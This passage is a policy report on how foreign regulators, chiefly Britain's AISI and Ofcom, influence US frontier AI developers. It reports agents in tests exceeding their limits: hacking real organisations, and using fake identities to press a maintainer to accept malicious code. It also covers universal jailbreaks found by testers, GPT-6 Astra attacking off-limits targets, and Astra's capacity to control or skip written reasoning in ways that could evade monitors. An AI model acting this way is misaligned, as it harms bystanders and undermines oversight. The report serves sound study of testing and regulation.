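# How far regulators in Britain, South Korea, Japan and China can reach US frontier AI developers

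## What does it take for a foreign regulator to reach a US AI developer?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies with most of their staff and computers in the United States. People in most of the world use their products, so governments elsewhere have looked for ways to influence how these companies test, secure and release their models. Britain tests models by agreement with the developers. South Korea has an AI statute that carries fines, Japan has one without penalties, and China regulates generative AI services offered to its public.

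How much influence a government needs depends on which dangers worry it. A misleading chatbot answer harms the person who reads it, and that person's own government can usually address this by requiring a label or a filter. Other dangers arise far from any customer. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. A rule about what chatbot users see in one country would not have prevented either incident.

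### Making a rule and making it effective

International law distinguishes jurisdiction to prescribe from jurisdiction to enforce. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's claim that its rules apply to a person or act, even one well beyond its borders. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to make those rules effective, for example by seizing property, searching premises or arresting people. This power generally stops at the state's borders, because no state may use its powers on another's territory without the other's consent.

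One basis for making rules for people abroad is the effects doctrine, which lets a state apply its law to foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts developed it in antitrust law, beginning with a 1945 ruling on an aluminium cartel whose members had made their agreement abroad. By the same reasoning, a government could claim authority over a training run in Texas if the resulting model endangered its residents. It is debatable how far the doctrine extends to such a case, because the harm from a badly tested model may never happen, whereas a cartel raises the prices buyers pay.

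Most laws on digital services rest on a more modest claim, that the company serves people in the country. Britain's Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on harmful material online, covers any company that provides an online service to people in the UK, wherever the company is, as Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains. Ofcom is the communications regulator that enforces the Act. In City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*, Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, compared online services to toys, saying that no company, whatever its home country, may sell unsafe toys to British children.

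4chan, an American message board, rejected the claim. After Ofcom provisionally fined it £20,000, the company sued in a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from enforcing the Act in the United States, as Hugo recounts in *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*. The fines later grew to £520,000, most of that for failing to introduce age checks, and the company refused to pay, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*.

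The American court dismissed 4chan's suit but made some remarks that favoured the company. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), a partisan article by 4chan's lawyer, quotes them. The court noted that 4chan says it has no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to collect any money in the United States. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They also do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments, even when the Constitution is not at stake. The court's remarks did not decide the case and do not bind later courts.

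The remark about penal judgments probably matters more for AI law than 4chan's free speech argument. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities may not raise a free speech issue at all, but a regulator's fine looks like a penalty whatever rule it enforces.

Ofcom's record of collecting fines shows how wide the gap between the two kinds of jurisdiction can be. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, and two of the providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report of Ofcom's chief executive telling another committee that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were carrying on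 as before.

These numbers don't carry over directly to OpenAI or Google. Ofcom began with small, mostly overseas services that posed particular risks, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay and to have British assets. Even Byrne counts only four refusals among roughly 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's orders.

### What a government can use against a refusal

Fines are the most visible penalty. Legislatures often set the maximum as a share of worldwide revenue so that it is large enough to matter to a very large company. Under the Online Safety Act, the limit is 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is the larger sum. But such a maximum can exceed what the state is able to collect. Suppose a developer earns 4% of its revenue in a country that allows fines of 10% of worldwide revenue. The maximum fine would equal two and a half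 years of sales there, and a developer with little property in the country might leave rather than pay. The state can really threaten only the property within its reach and the profit the company expects from staying.

A regulator can enforce a fine more easily against a foreign company that has local assets and staff. When a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can ask a British court to confirm an unpaid fine as a debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the property. Otherwise Ofcom has to trace assets or individuals in other countries, where a court may decline to recognise the British judgment. Frontier developers are more exposed than 4chan because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters there. Some laws also oblige a foreign company to appoint a local representative, which gives the regulator someone to write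 to but does not by itself provide assets to seize.

Regulators can also order a company to hand over documents, give access to a model, change a product or stop offering it. Orders for information are usually the easiest to obey, and they often come first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with the power to demand documents and information. Large companies may resist such demands in court. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies argued unsuccessfully that Ofcom's requests for data on content moderation were too burdensome. 4chan instead denied that Ofcom had any authority over it, but a business that wants to keep its British customers has good reason to contest a demand in court.

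Blocking is the last resort against a service that stays online and ignores other enforcement. A British court can require internet providers to cut off access to a site, but only if the site's operator is still breaching its duties; an unpaid fine is not enough. An operator that has started geoblocking, or refusing users by location, may have ended the breach and so escaped the block. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could change both rules. Neither the present law nor these suggestions would allow Ofcom to shut a site down worldwide.

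Blocking a frontier model would also harm the country more than blocking a message board. Many businesses build models into their own software through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and a full block would break those products. Determined users could often get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. A government may therefore hesitate to block a model, even though blocking is the one measure that does not depend on the company's cooperation.

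A regulator that cannot compel a developer can still influence it through government contracts, publicity and technical help. A ministry that buys AI services can write testing or security conditions into the contract, which the developer accepts by signing. A regulator can announce that a company refused a test, which may trouble its customers and investors. Where officials know things the developer does not, for instance about weapons or state-backed hacking, a company that wants this knowledge has a reason to let government testers in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, depends heavily on this exchange. The weakness of all these arrangements is that the company can withdraw and lose only the contract, some goodwill or the help.

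### Safety practice and local market conduct

A government may have strong leverage over a developer and still use it in ways that don't change the model. Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce a model's dangers wherever people use it, including risk assessment, testing, safeguards, security and release decisions. Local market conduct is what a company does only for its users in one country, such as labelling, content filtering, registration, data handling or withdrawing a service.

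The distinction follows from how developers build and sell models. A developer spends heavily to train one set of weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and can then use them to serve users in many countries. Putting a different notice, filter or contract around the model for each country costs little by comparison. Some obligations are hard to place on either side of the distinction.

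If a country forbids chatbots to produce certain content, a developer can filter the answers it sends to users there and leave the model unchanged. It can also train the model to refuse, which may affect users everywhere. The legal duty is the same either way, so the rule can't be classified by the method the developer chose. A better test is whether a local filter would have been enough. If so, the rule concerns conduct in the local market, and the developer itself chose to make the change worldwide.

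The reason for the change also matters, because a global change is not necessarily a safety practice. For example, a model trained never to insult a head of state behaves differently for every user, but it is no less likely to help with a cyberattack.

A duty to report incidents to one government can affect a developer's safety practices across its operations, even if the public never sees the reports. A developer can report only the incidents it notices, so if the law also requires it to track and document them, it needs monitoring and records across its operations. A report can also lead to further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that after the summer's breaches, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices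 in response. A company could truthfully answer that it had changed nothing, but it would be reluctant to do so.

A delayed release is harder to classify, because deciding when to release a model is part of safety practice, while withholding it from one country is local market conduct. The classification depends on what the developer does during the delay. If it launches everywhere else on schedule and spends the delay on registration papers, the delay is local market conduct, and only local users notice it. The country gains little protection from a model that could help attackers, since an attacker abroad can use the model against targets inside it. If the developer holds back the worldwide launch until a foreign government has finished its tests, or finds a flaw during the delay and fixes it for everyone, the delay is part of its safety practice.

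Regulators also have much more trouble checking safety practice than checking whether a chatbot carries a label, which any user can see. They need access to the company to learn whether staff ran a test properly and acted on the result. This problem exists even under a binding law with large fines, according to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. Its signatories point out that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to become able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

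### Four questions for every regime

These distinctions lead to four questions that make very different regimes comparable.

1. Does the rule cover the firm? Some rules apply to any company with users in the country, some only to models above a certain size, and some only to domestic companies. Coverage can also depend on the activity. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disputed in October 2026 whether it reached the agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg took a different view: the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

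2. Does it concern how the model is built and tested? The answer lies in the duties themselves. A statute with "safety" in its title may require nothing beyond labels and a complaints office, while a short clause on security may affect a developer's data centres.

3. What follows a refusal? The maximum penalty is only part of the answer, since the state must also be able to collect it or shut the company out. Some governments rely on soft law, meaning guidelines, requests and principles that they expect firms to follow but cannot penalise them for ignoring. A refusal then costs the firm goodwill or access, if it costs anything.

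4. Can the firm comply in that country alone? If it can, users elsewhere may see no difference. The exception is the Brussels effect, the spread of one market's rules worldwide because firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Leaving the country is the extreme form of local compliance.

The EU's AI Act is the standard of comparison for binding foreign law on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers companies outside the EU that place such models on the EU market and requires them to appoint a representative there. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Article 55* requires their developers to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate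 cybersecurity. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models already on the market, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can also be fined for withholding information or access to a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A developer cannot easily test or secure the same weights for Europe alone, so its practical alternative to complying is to keep the model off the EU market. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents and had not opened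 a formal investigation of either company, though Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to do so.

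## What does British testing change in American models?

Britain has no law requiring AI developers to hand over models for testing. It influences American models mainly through AISI, a directorate of the government's science department. AISI cannot stop a release, but its findings have led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair the safeguards around several models and, in one case, to redesign them.

### How the arrangement arose

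The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile republished by The Star. That November, he announced the institute at a summit on AI safety for ministers and company leaders at Bletchley Park. The leading developers there supported government testing of their models before and after release, but took on no legal duty to provide the models.

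By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI access to their upcoming models, and Anthropic was still discussing with AISI how such tests might work.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before release, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. The promise on outside testing was looser, requiring companies only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments. OpenAI and Anthropic are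 American companies, so either could keep this promise without showing a model to Britain's AISI.

AISI gained more access through agreements with individual companies. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. AISI added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards.

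The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no legal force. They set out what both sides hope to do on public services and economic growth as well as security. Neither obliges the company to submit a particular model, allow a minimum time for testing or delay a launch if AISI finds a problem. AISI presumably also accepts confidentiality terms before it receives unreleased software. Those terms may well be binding, but a promise of confidentiality doesn't entitle AISI to receive the software.

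In return, AISI can offer companies mostly skill. It has about 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, though the two sums may not cover the same period, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

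### How a test works

No statute sets a procedure for this testing, and practice varies by company. The most detailed accounts date from September 2025. OpenAI described its work with the US and UK government institutes, CAISI and AISI, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and Anthropic did the same in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

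AISI's access can begin months before a launch. In May 2025, OpenAI let AISI start testing its safeguards against biological misuse. Testing continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. Anthropic also gave testers access at several stages of development, and they kept finding weaknesses after deployment.

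The testers receive much more than a customer does. A customer uses a model that the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests, while separate programs called classifiers check the conversation and can block it. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some of these guardrails removed, prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts so that the testers could keep working after attempts that would have got a customer banned. Anthropic supplied the numerical scores from its classifiers, descriptions of how its safeguards fit together, and details of known vulnerabilities.

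Testers use a model without guardrails to learn what an attacker could do after defeating every protection. They then send the same requests to the protected model to see how much the safeguards hold back. A classifier score shows them whether a failed attempt came close, which a refusal alone would not. According to The Star, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models. They can find a fault in a nearly finished model but will often be unable to trace it to a decision made during training.

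Some of AISI's tests measure capability, such as how well a model can hack into a network or help with dangerous biology. Others, called safeguard tests, measure how hard it is to get that help from a model with its protections in place. In these, AISI mainly looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the protections across many forbidden requests. AISI also runs alignment tests, which check whether a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

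Findings go directly to the company's technical staff. During the 2025 work, AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. OpenAI also built special configurations for further tests based on earlier results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

The company then decides whether to release the model. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, the company's leadership made the decision after an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks, and it often includes outside testers' results. AISI publishes some findings itself and shares others only with companies and certain government agencies.

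### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2025

During the work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, correct how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further. OpenAI did not give a number for each kind of fix or say that every report led to one. It described one group of weaknesses in the product's configuration that could have let harmful material pass without triggering moderation, and it made a range of changes to close them. It also measured and improved its monitors using the universal jailbreaks that AISI had discovered.

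VentureBeat reported that outside testers found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent. By the end of the most intensive period of testing, AISI judged that OpenAI had substantially strengthened the whole system. AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker doing the same and ban the account. OpenAI also reported fixing two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but CAISI found those, so they don't count towards Britain's results.

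Anthropic let AISI and CAISI test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. The tests covered models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the institutes found and used others to improve detection. One universal jailbreak led it to fundamentally restructure its safeguards, because it decided that a patch alone would leave the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic credits the two institutes together, so it is impossible to tell how much of this was British work.

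OpenAI and Anthropic made these changes to the safeguards on products they sell in many countries, so the changes count as safety practice. Neither company described a separate version for British users. The changes mostly affected the layers around the model, such as classifiers, monitors and product settings. There is much less public evidence that AISI has influenced how American developers train their main models.

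The companies wrote most of this evidence themselves, and they benefit from looking responsive. Neither published a before-and-after measurement, such as how many hours a skilled attacker would need before and after the repairs. AISI's agreement with OpenAI's account makes it somewhat more credible, though AISI also benefits when cooperation looks successful. Later results suggest that the repairs make misuse harder without preventing it. In 2026 AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and they have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

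### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

AISI found continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden data, and significant improvement in simulations of longer attacks. One simulation that AISI used on recent Anthropic and OpenAI models has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

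No published account describes a change to Mythos Preview that resulted from AISI's test. British officials did learn early from the test what attackers might soon be able to do, and outsiders got an assessment from someone other than the model's developer. AISI has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, on how defenders can use advanced AI. For a government preparing hospitals and banks for new attacks, early warning may be as useful as a repaired classifier, but it gives the government no control over the model.

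### The cyber-testing incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI had agents try to break into a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so the count overstates the number of separate events.

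In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempts from succeeding.

The test conditions differed greatly from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents misused the internet access but did not break out of their sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems.

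Mistakes in the setup also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had not specifically told the agents to keep their internet use within limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, or how far the agents had treated the situation as fictional.

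In response, AISI built finer controls on internet access into its simulated networks and now requires staff to justify opening a connection. It began introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also started auditing past evaluations and planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

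OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI had detected it. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to agree on a test's scope, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, and how quickly testers must report incidents. It also responded to a separate incident in which a model exploited a real website, which Irregular, a private security company that tests OpenAI's models, had just reported.

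Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. Anthropic also planned its own assessment of the transcripts from AISI's test. In its later simulations, the next model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Ticong does not link this drop to AISI's findings, and Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

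The incident may also weaken AISI's position with developers. Before July, AISI could present open internet access and disabled safeguards as common practice. Developers now have a good reason to examine requests for them closely and refuse some. Stricter conditions protect bystanders, but they also give developers more say over how realistic a test can be.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI used what it had seen to build a new alignment test, and tested GPT-6 Astra early on. The test placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool, so Astra could not reach a real system. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. This drop suggests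 that the vague instructions in July mattered a good deal.

Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If the model attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, this result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI began follow-up experiments to examine this possibility.

In one of OpenAI's own alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted, off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the better aligned of the two models. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results could be correct, since they come from different situations. Still, AISI had found a weakness in an area where OpenAI's own tests looked good, which is a strong argument for having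 a second tester.

AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra. Developers often check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misconduct. These checks become less reliable if a model can control what it writes there or solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

- AISI instructed the models to follow a constraint in how they wrote their reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.
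- Without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is a measure of problem length at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the problems had appeared in its training data.

AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra could actually do so. OpenAI's tests also showed a decline in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with a new system for monitoring customers' use of the model. OpenAI says that system came from its experience using Astra internally, and does not report any change to the model in response to AISI's findings. AISI's clearest effect in this case was on what the public could learn about the model at launch.

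### Why companies cooperate without a legal duty

The companies have explained some of their reasons. Anthropic values the government's knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and OpenAI also mentions national security expertise. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

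Reputation is also a documented motive, though it is stated indirectly. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis builds accountability and trust in its systems. It also argued that cooperation helps governments develop well-informed practices for the industry, which suggests that it wants to shape the standards officials adopt.

Companies may have other motives for giving AISI access, but these are inferences. AISI provides skilled testers at the British taxpayer's expense. The government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also concern AI in public services, so a company hoping for government contracts has reason to stay on good terms with AISI. And ministers have less reason to legislate while companies already do voluntarily what a law would require. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names contracts or avoiding legislation as a reason. Both motives are plausible, but it is hard to know how much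 they matter.

AISI's expertise is a good reason for developers to cooperate only while it finds things that others miss. For Astra, OpenAI also used four private organisations to search for jailbreaks, and one measured portion of its own automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of work by specialised AI chips (GPU-hours). If private testers become as good as AISI at breaking safeguards, the case for cooperating will depend less on that skill and more on AISI's access to secret government knowledge.

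### Who takes part, and what voluntary testing leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic remain the most visible American participants. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI would keep pre-release access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). His statement followed a reversal by the White House, which had asked developers not to share new models with AISI (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Google DeepMind and Microsoft also have partnerships with AISI, but much less is public about what they changed after its tests.

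Critics object that the companies choose which models AISI sees. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians had already accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Time magazine reported that AISI had received that model only after its release. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's whole way of working depends on developers' goodwill.

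AISI can still do some testing if a developer refuses to cooperate. It can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and has done so with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It can also examine a commercial model after release, as any customer could. Neither option gives it time before launch to test a version without safeguards, which is what it needs most from OpenAI or Anthropic.

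Short testing periods are another problem. AISI said it had limited time to study Astra's monitorability and could not complete the tests that involved agents. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tested the same model for deception, had three days. It warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence because the testing period was so short and the model often showed signs of having recognised the tests.

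Supporters of the present arrangement can point to the months AISI spent on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before a launch. This argument is strong for safeguards, because a company can carry much of the same protection from one model to the next. It is weaker for a new model's behaviour, because testers can examine that only once a nearly finished version exists, and by then the company may already have chosen a launch date.

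The most basic objection is that AISI cannot stop a release, however bad the results. Its defenders can argue that companies share prototypes and internal weaknesses more freely with a tester that has no power to punish them. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks safeguards, described companies as working with the institute to strengthen their systems. The defenders are probably partly right, since a regulator could not easily order a company to be enthusiastic about holding weekly meetings or building special test versions. But drug companies give detailed data to regulators that can refuse their products, so the power to block a release does not rule out close technical work. If Parliament made testing compulsory, AISI could at least insist on seeing a model that its developer would rather withhold.

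## Could Britain and Australia replace voluntary cooperation with law?

Both countries could pass laws that require American developers to have their models tested. Australia has announced such a law, while Britain wants an international agreement first. Britain already has laws on illegal content and personal data that apply to chatbots run from abroad, but none of them gives the government a general right to examine a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

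### What British law already covers

The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act therefore does not regulate a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography.

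Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover every answer. Suppose a user asks for help with an investment scam. If the chatbot searches the web, its reply may count as search content, in which case the provider has duties to protect users from illegal material in it. Those duties do not apply if the chatbot generates the reply from its training and the user cannot share it with others on the service.

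Where the Act does apply, Ofcom has the powers described earlier, including fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and court-ordered blocking. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service.

Data protection law reaches further in one respect, because it covers the personal data used to train a model as well as the data handled when people use the product. It also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to stop using data unlawfully, which could affect how a developer builds its models. But the law protects people whose personal data is used, so a developer could comply with every privacy rule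 and still release a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network.

### The Grok case

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and sharing them on the social network X. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, and it works both as an account on X and as a separate service. On 5 January, Ofcom asked X to explain how the images had spread at such scale. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January and began sending legally binding requests for information the following week.

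Ofcom wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images, tried to prevent them and taken them down quickly. It did not order X or xAI to change the model.

X changed the product within days anyway. It announced on 14 January that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users worldwide. It also said it would geoblock the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Ofcom called the measures a "welcome development" the next day but kept its investigation open, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

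It is hard to say how much of this Ofcom caused, because other countries also acted against Grok. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it altogether, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation.

Another change is easier to trace to Ofcom. While examining X's evidence, Ofcom found that account holders without a verified adult age could sometimes see pornography that X had put behind an age check. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom did not say whether X also fixed it outside Britain.

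On 14 October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It made no findings on the part it set aside. By then the investigation had been open for nine months, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision against X.

Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images because of the gap in the Act. It considered only whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. The ICO could investigate more broadly, and on 3 February it opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers Grok's development as well as its use. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. This investigation comes closer than any other British action on Grok to examining how xAI built the model.

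X could have met Ofcom's concerns about illegal images with a filter for British users alone, because the Act protects people in the UK. The case is therefore about conduct in the local market, even though X chose to apply one of its restrictions to everyone.

### Closing the gap for chatbots

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act by extending it to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. They can use this power to deal with illegal AI-generated content or with the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", a list of serious crimes. The 2026 Act also created offences, which apply to companies as well as individuals, aimed at AI generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material,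 as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. Ministers are asking only how to close the gap, according to *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), a Reuters report. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and reduce that risk, with the same maximum fines as under the present Act. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the culture department, adds that the consultation also covers generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

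These regulations would bring many more American AI services within Ofcom's reach, but a developer could probably comply by filtering what British users see. The power over AI services that facilitate crimes could take Ofcom beyond filtering, because a provider has to test what a model can do to assess whether it helps people commit fraud, for example. Such testing resembles some of AISI's work on misuse, but the announced plan does not require a developer to test before launch or to let a government tester take part.

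The Online Safety Act also shows how long such rules can take to come into force. It became law in October 2023, and the government expects it to be fully in force only by mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that delay was always likely because the scheme required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of statutory documents. AI developers release new models every few months, so a testing law designed the same way could be out of date before it took effect.

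### The debate over a British AI bill

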